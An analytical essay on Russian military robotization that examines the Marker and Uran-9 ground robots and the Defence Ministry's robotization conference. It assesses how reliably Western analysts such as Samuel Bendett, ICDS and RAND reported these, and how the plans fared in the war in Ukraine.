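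According to *In Russia started testing the Marker UGV* (Way, 2019), FPI expected ground robots to do more on their own as the operator's involvement gradually decreased. On 17 October 2019 the developers tested a module that launched a cluster of small reconnaissance drones from the Marker. Rovery (2019) reported that the drones could work separately or as a group, and also described a larger body and a vision system using neural networks. The test was a practical trial of the group use that the 2017 conference had discussed. Rovery described the module but reported no results, so it is hard to tell how well the drones cooperated.

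The plan in 2020 was more ambitious. Bendett told CNAS that the operator would only designate a target, after which Marker would plan its route, get around obstacles, and select and use the best weapon. This would count as having a human in the loop only if the operator had to approve the final shot. Bendett also said that the developers eventually wanted Marker to be fully autonomous, which would be difficult to reconcile with the official line.

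Marker reached the war in Ukraine through Dmitry Rogozin, the first chairman of FPI's trustees. By 2023 he was leading a group of military advisers called the Tsar Wolves, and on 2 February he announced that four Markers had arrived in the Donbas. TASS's *Four Russian combat robots arrive in Donbass, says ex-space chief* reports him saying that specialists were starting to load images of targets and test algorithms for fighting as a group. The Modern War Institute's *Bureaucrat's Gambit* describes his video as showing two vehicles coming off trucks, so the figure of four is based only on his statement.

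According to Army Recognition, Rogozin told reporters that Marker carried an electronic catalogue of targets in visible light and infrared, and that once it had images of the Abrams and Leopard tanks it could detect and hit them automatically. Image recognition could plausibly identify a tank from a catalogue, at least in good conditions. If Rogozin meant "automatically" literally, Marker would also fire without a person's approval. He was promoting the robot, so his claim is poor evidence that Marker could do this or that the ministry would have allowed it.

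The deployment was also small. Hauptman (2023), in *Russia Says It Will Fast-Track Testing of Tank-Killing Robot in Ukraine*, wrote that only five Markers existed and that earlier tests had mainly involved reconnaissance. Bendett told him that Marker had always been a proof of concept, so deploying it raised "more questions than answers". In Popular Science's *Russia's robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool*, he found the reconnaissance version more plausible than a fight against two of the world's most powerful tanks. These accounts support the claim that Marker was delivered for testing at the front, but they include no confirmed case of it finding or destroying a target there.

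Developers were still refining the use of missile systems on Marker after the announcement, according to a May 2023 news item on Deagel, a site that collects military data. The Turkish site SavunmaTR later reported that wheeled and tracked versions were in production, with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres on roads. Production would be a major change from five experimental vehicles, but SavunmaTR's report is weak evidence that the army has adopted Marker.

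## How Western analysts reported the conference, and how their reading held up

Much of what English-language readers could learn about the purpose of the robotization conference came from Samuel Bendett of CNA, which the US government funds and which, according to slides from CNA (2020), serves the Navy and other defence agencies. In June 2020 he told a CNAS audience that he used only public sources and that everything was "extrapolated from the Russian language media". Most of the 62 notes in *The Rise of Russia’s Hi-Tech Military* (Bendett, 2019) cite Russian news agencies, newspapers, broadcasters and the Defence Ministry's website.

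An analyst who reads widely in Russian can find much that the English-language press misses, but mostly sees what officials and firms have chosen to publish. Bendett knew this, and wrote in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018) that Russian manufacturers, like American ones, sometimes talk up a product to create demand before anyone has shown that it works. Earlier the same month, he said of Russian claims about self-learning weapons that "the real proof would be public testing and evaluation" by the ministry (American Foreign Policy Council, *AFPC Fellow for Russia Samuel Bendett comments on developments*, 2018).

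### Three accounts of one conference

Bendett's description of the conference changed. In December 2017 he said it began in 2016 and presented it as part of a new effort to coordinate work that firms had been doing separately. In June 2018 he described it as a place where military and industry decision-makers could have a better dialogue. In June 2020 he told CNAS that the ministry had hosted it since 2017, and that participants met to discuss research and develop standards.

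The earlier date is correct. UIMC issued its press release from the first meeting in February 2016, and Kazan Federal University called the March 2017 meeting the "Second" conference. Bendett was most likely a year out in his 2020 talk. He may have meant another event, since he called it "The Robotics Development in the Armed Forces", but he translated names loosely throughout that talk. The ministry's 2014 programme, which he had called "Creation of Prospective Military Robotics", became "Developing Military Robotics", and FPI changed from the Foundation for Advanced Studies to the Advanced Research Foundation. The date makes little difference to his argument, but anyone relying on the 2020 talk would mistake the second meeting for the first.

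Bendett's statement about standards is harder to check. In 2018 he had attributed that task to the ministry's robotics centre, working with industry, which fits the other evidence better. Mironov had spoken only of recommendations and "common approaches" for the 2017 meeting. A large meeting can show the people drafting a standard where soldiers and manufacturers disagree, but they still have to write it. Bendett didn't name a standard that came out of the conference, and he was probably describing what the ministry hoped to get from it.

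Bendett was also inconsistent about how well the new coordination was working. His 2017 essay warned about overlapping agencies and predicted that the forces would ask for more than the budget allowed. Six weeks later, in *Russia Is Poised To Surprise The US In Battlefield Robotics* (2018), he wrote that close agreement between the country's leaders and the ministry had "vastly streamlined" the funding, development and deployment of unmanned systems. Both could be true, because a president and a defence minister can agree quickly on what they want while the agencies below them duplicate each other's work. But the article offered little evidence of streamlined deployment of ground vehicles. Apart from mine-clearing and small reconnaissance robots in Syria, those it listed were mostly testbeds.

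### FPI beside the conference

None of these accounts says that FPI took part. In his 2017 essay, Bendett mentioned FPI in the sentence right after the one about the conference, so someone reading quickly could easily connect the two. He left FPI out of his 2018 description of the conference, and in the CNAS talk he discussed the Army forum between the conference and FPI.

When he did write about FPI, he wrote mostly about its machines. In the 2017 essay he credited it with helping to develop a ground vehicle for Russian special forces. At CNAS he mentioned the Sarma, an underwater robot meant to navigate the Northern Sea Route on its own, and the Vityaz, which had recently reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench. FPI, Russian design bureaus and the navy all had input into the Vityaz, which makes it a clearer example of cooperation between FPI and the armed forces than anything he reported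 about the conference.

Bendett did place FPI at another ministry event, the March 2018 conference on artificial intelligence. He wrote in his 2019 article that FPI announced its four AI priorities there, a detail missing from his other accounts of the proposal. But he dated the announcement to 20 March, citing RIA Novosti, while the TASS reports he cited for speeches at the conference date from 14 and 15 March. FPI may have presented its priorities there and RIA Novosti reported them several days later, or Bendett may have treated two separate events as one. Either way, he named FPI as a participant when he thought it had been one. His silence about FPI at the robotization conference is therefore some evidence that it didn't take part, but not much, because he never listed who attended.

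### Estonian and American assessments

In *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (2021), written for the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), a think tank in Tallinn, Allik, Fahey and colleagues studied Russian military thought through articles by Russian officers and theorists, along with press reports and FPI's website. They also sketched how Russian forces might use robots in a future war and what this would mean for Estonia and NATO. They concluded that Russia took the prospect of robotic warfare very seriously, even though many of the machines at its exhibitions would never become usable weapons.

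The five did not discuss the robotization conference in their main text. They mentioned Shoigu's commission and quoted a retired general, Vladimir Ostankov, on a new General Staff unit that worked on linking reconnaissance to strikes. They thought it highly likely that this unit was also helping to plan the requirements for robots. If so, officers may have settled some of the most important questions inside the General Staff, and the conference would have been only one of several places for discussing them.

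One of their conclusions is doubtful. They contrasted a Western wish to save soldiers' lives with a Russian wish for greater effect in battle, citing an engineer from the ministry's robotics centre who said that a soldier in combat makes only 15–20% of decisions consciously. His remark shows an interest in performance, but not that the ministry cared less about casualties. The ministry's own definition of robotization included reducing casualties among the main aims, and Bendett listed saving lives first among the advantages that the Russian defence establishment saw in robots.

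Allik and colleagues' praise of FPI is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it had appeared before. They placed the foundation at the "cutting edge" of research on autonomous ground robots and listed its fields of work. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Pursues Artificial Intelligence for Military Application* (2019) had used the same phrase and list, and both texts cite the same February 2019 item about the Marker video on the Russian site Military Review. Roger McDermott, one of the five, had often written for Eurasia Daily Monitor, which may explain the overlap. The 2019 article also counted FPI among Russia's "military research centers", which blurs the foundation's separation from the ministry. Allik and colleagues also cited Bendett several times, so their agreement with him is not always independent confirmation.

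RAND, an American research organisation, published its assessment in March 2023. Krystyna Marcinek and Eugeniu Han asked how much autonomy the Russian military would give machines, whether it wanted to replace soldiers or only assist them, and whether Moscow could deliver on its promises. The report's subtitle, *Robotization of the Armed Forces*, is almost the conference's name, but in its summary RAND uses the phrase for the whole Russian vision and mentions neither the conference nor FPI.

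Marcinek and Han found that the military wanted unmanned systems to replace soldiers and hoped they would be a cheap answer to its opponents' expensive weapons. Progress was slow. Russia lagged behind the United States, Israel and China, and its first armed drone entered service only in late 2020. They argued that long-term success would depend on whether private firms, universities, the defence industry and the armed forces could develop technology together. They expected this cooperation to remain weak, and sanctions to make the problem worse. This is a more demanding test than Bendett's in 2017, because a ministry can bring all these groups together at a conference without giving a small firm any way to try its software with a combat unit.

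### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 was among the robots at the 2017 exhibition, and its trial in Syria is the best-documented comparison between a robot as exhibited and as used in war. A.P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, presented the results at the conference "Actual Problems of Protection and Security". It met at the Kuznetsov Naval Academy in St Petersburg from 3 to 6 April 2018, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*.

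The 2018 meeting where Anisimov spoke was part of a series separate from the robotization conference, which Karapetyan connects with the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. Bendett and Defence Blog both call the 2018 meeting the tenth, which is probably wrong. Karapetyan (2022) reported the opening of the 25th in April 2022, so if the series is annual, the 2018 meeting was the 21st.

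The most serious fault was in the control link. The Uran-9's designers meant it to be controlled from up to three kilometres away, but among low buildings in Syria the range fell to 300–500 metres. An operator that close may be exposed to the fire the robot is supposed to face for him. The crews also lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.

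The robot's 30 mm cannon also suffered six delays and one complete failure. Because neither the gun nor the sights were stabilised, the robot had to stop to fire. It could not identify targets more than two kilometres away, and one of its optical systems produced many false signals. Its rollers and suspension springs were unreliable, so it needed frequent repairs in the field.

Anisimov concluded that robots of this kind would not be able to fight effectively for another ten to fifteen years. Until then, he suggested using them once each, against fixed and well-defended positions, with repair crews nearby. Bendett added "if true" when he reported this. The caution was reasonable, because his account and Defence Blog's were both based on one presentation. But Anisimov worked for the ministry and had no obvious reason to make its robot look worse than it was. Bendett also noted that a publicity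 video had already shown the Uran-9 firing its machine guns on the move but its cannon only at a standstill.

The ministry's researchers deserve credit for identifying these faults and discussing them publicly, but the ministry's decision to buy the robot is harder to defend. The army's planned purchase of the Uran-9 was announced in January 2019, and Bendett wrote that year that the robot had failed "along all major criteria". The September 2018 upgrade that Allik and colleagues describe increased the number of thermobaric rockets from six to twelve but would not have improved the radio link. Freedberg (2021) reported that Russia had created a unit equipped with the robot by April 2021. The ministry may have fixed the worst faults without saying so, or it may have wanted a unit that could learn by using an imperfect machine. If neither is true, the robot's testers had too little influence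 on the decision to buy it.

Allik and colleagues took a more favourable view of such failures, arguing that even unsuccessful trials had given the Russian military and industry knowledge that many NATO members lacked. That is plausible, and Bendett told CNAS that manufacturers had staff in Syria who could adjust equipment on the spot. However, a technician could not easily have fixed the Uran-9's main faults in the field.

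### The plans and the war in Ukraine

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine tested the ministry's plans much more severely. Bondar's 2026 study used official documents and media reports, as well as sources that Bendett's earlier articles lacked. She followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed groups of engineers and volunteers, and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers. The soldiers are a party to the war, but they have seen which Russian drones reach them and what the drones do, so their accounts come closer to the proof Bendett had asked for than an exhibition could.

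She found that AI worked best in the products of companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. These companies have more varied data than a closed military programme, and they can try new software versions in ordinary use, see where they fail and retrain them. Private drone schools also helped by quickly adding new models to their courses and passing operators' complaints to the engineers. When a design worked, its makers adapted it for reconnaissance, attack or carrying supplies by making small changes to the airframe and software.

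The conference was also meant to bring users and makers together, but it could collect complaints only once a year, and a wartime workshop may change its drone many times in that period. The ministry had expected to state its requirements first and have firms build to them. In Bondar's account, the state often steps in only after a design has worked in combat. This undercuts Bendett's January 2018 claim that alignment at the top had streamlined development and deployment. His warnings about bureaucracy, budgets and untested claims have held up better.

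Russia has nevertheless gained some of the abilities the ministry wanted. Bondar concluded that it has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted examples found no equipment for communicating with an operator, but enough onboard computing power to run AI software. The drones flew through jamming, chose their own targets and used visual markings to coordinate as a group. These abilities match several items on the wish list Bendett described in 2020. They are also very hard to reconcile with Russia's official position that a person must approve each use of force, and Bondar reports that Russia has kept developing the drone's use despite civilian casualties. The specialists' findings don't show whether a ministry programme or a private workshop first designed the V2U.

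The ministry's plan for domestic components has gone badly. Bendett said in 2020 that Russian-made parts were becoming an official requirement for unmanned systems. In Russian drones that Ukraine had recovered, Bondar counted 705 components capable of supporting AI, more than half of them from companies headquartered in the United States. American firms made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory.

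The Russian state still plans centrally and has not left drones to volunteers. Bondar describes a planned National AI Headquarters that would stand above the ministries, a presidential commission on AI, and a target of 130,000 large drones a year. But central planning has become more useful for expanding production of a proven design than for choosing the design.

Aerial drones provide the best argument that the earlier institutions still mattered. Bendett put the military's fleet at about 140 drones in 2012 and more than 2,000 in 2020, with at least 40 companies of drone operators. According to Allik and colleagues, every manoeuvre and artillery brigade had such a company, and crews had learned in Ukraine and Syria to find targets for the guns. Russia therefore began the full-scale war with trained operators and an established way of using them. The ministry's programme to 2025 covered aerial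 drones, and its work on common requirements may have made it easier to standardise volunteers' designs later. But the ministry had started creating drone departments in 2012, before the programme or the conference existed, so it is hard to say how much either added. The argument is much weaker for ground combat robots, given the Uran-9's record and the large share of wartime ground robots that came from industry and volunteers.

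FPI has had some contact with the new drone makers. In August 2024 one of its representatives attended a small seminar on countering drones at the Moscow Power Engineering Institute. The other participants included a reserve airborne officer from a company making drones for the war and a representative of a Rosatom firm. They discussed terms and definitions, the direction of drone development and the subject of their next meeting.
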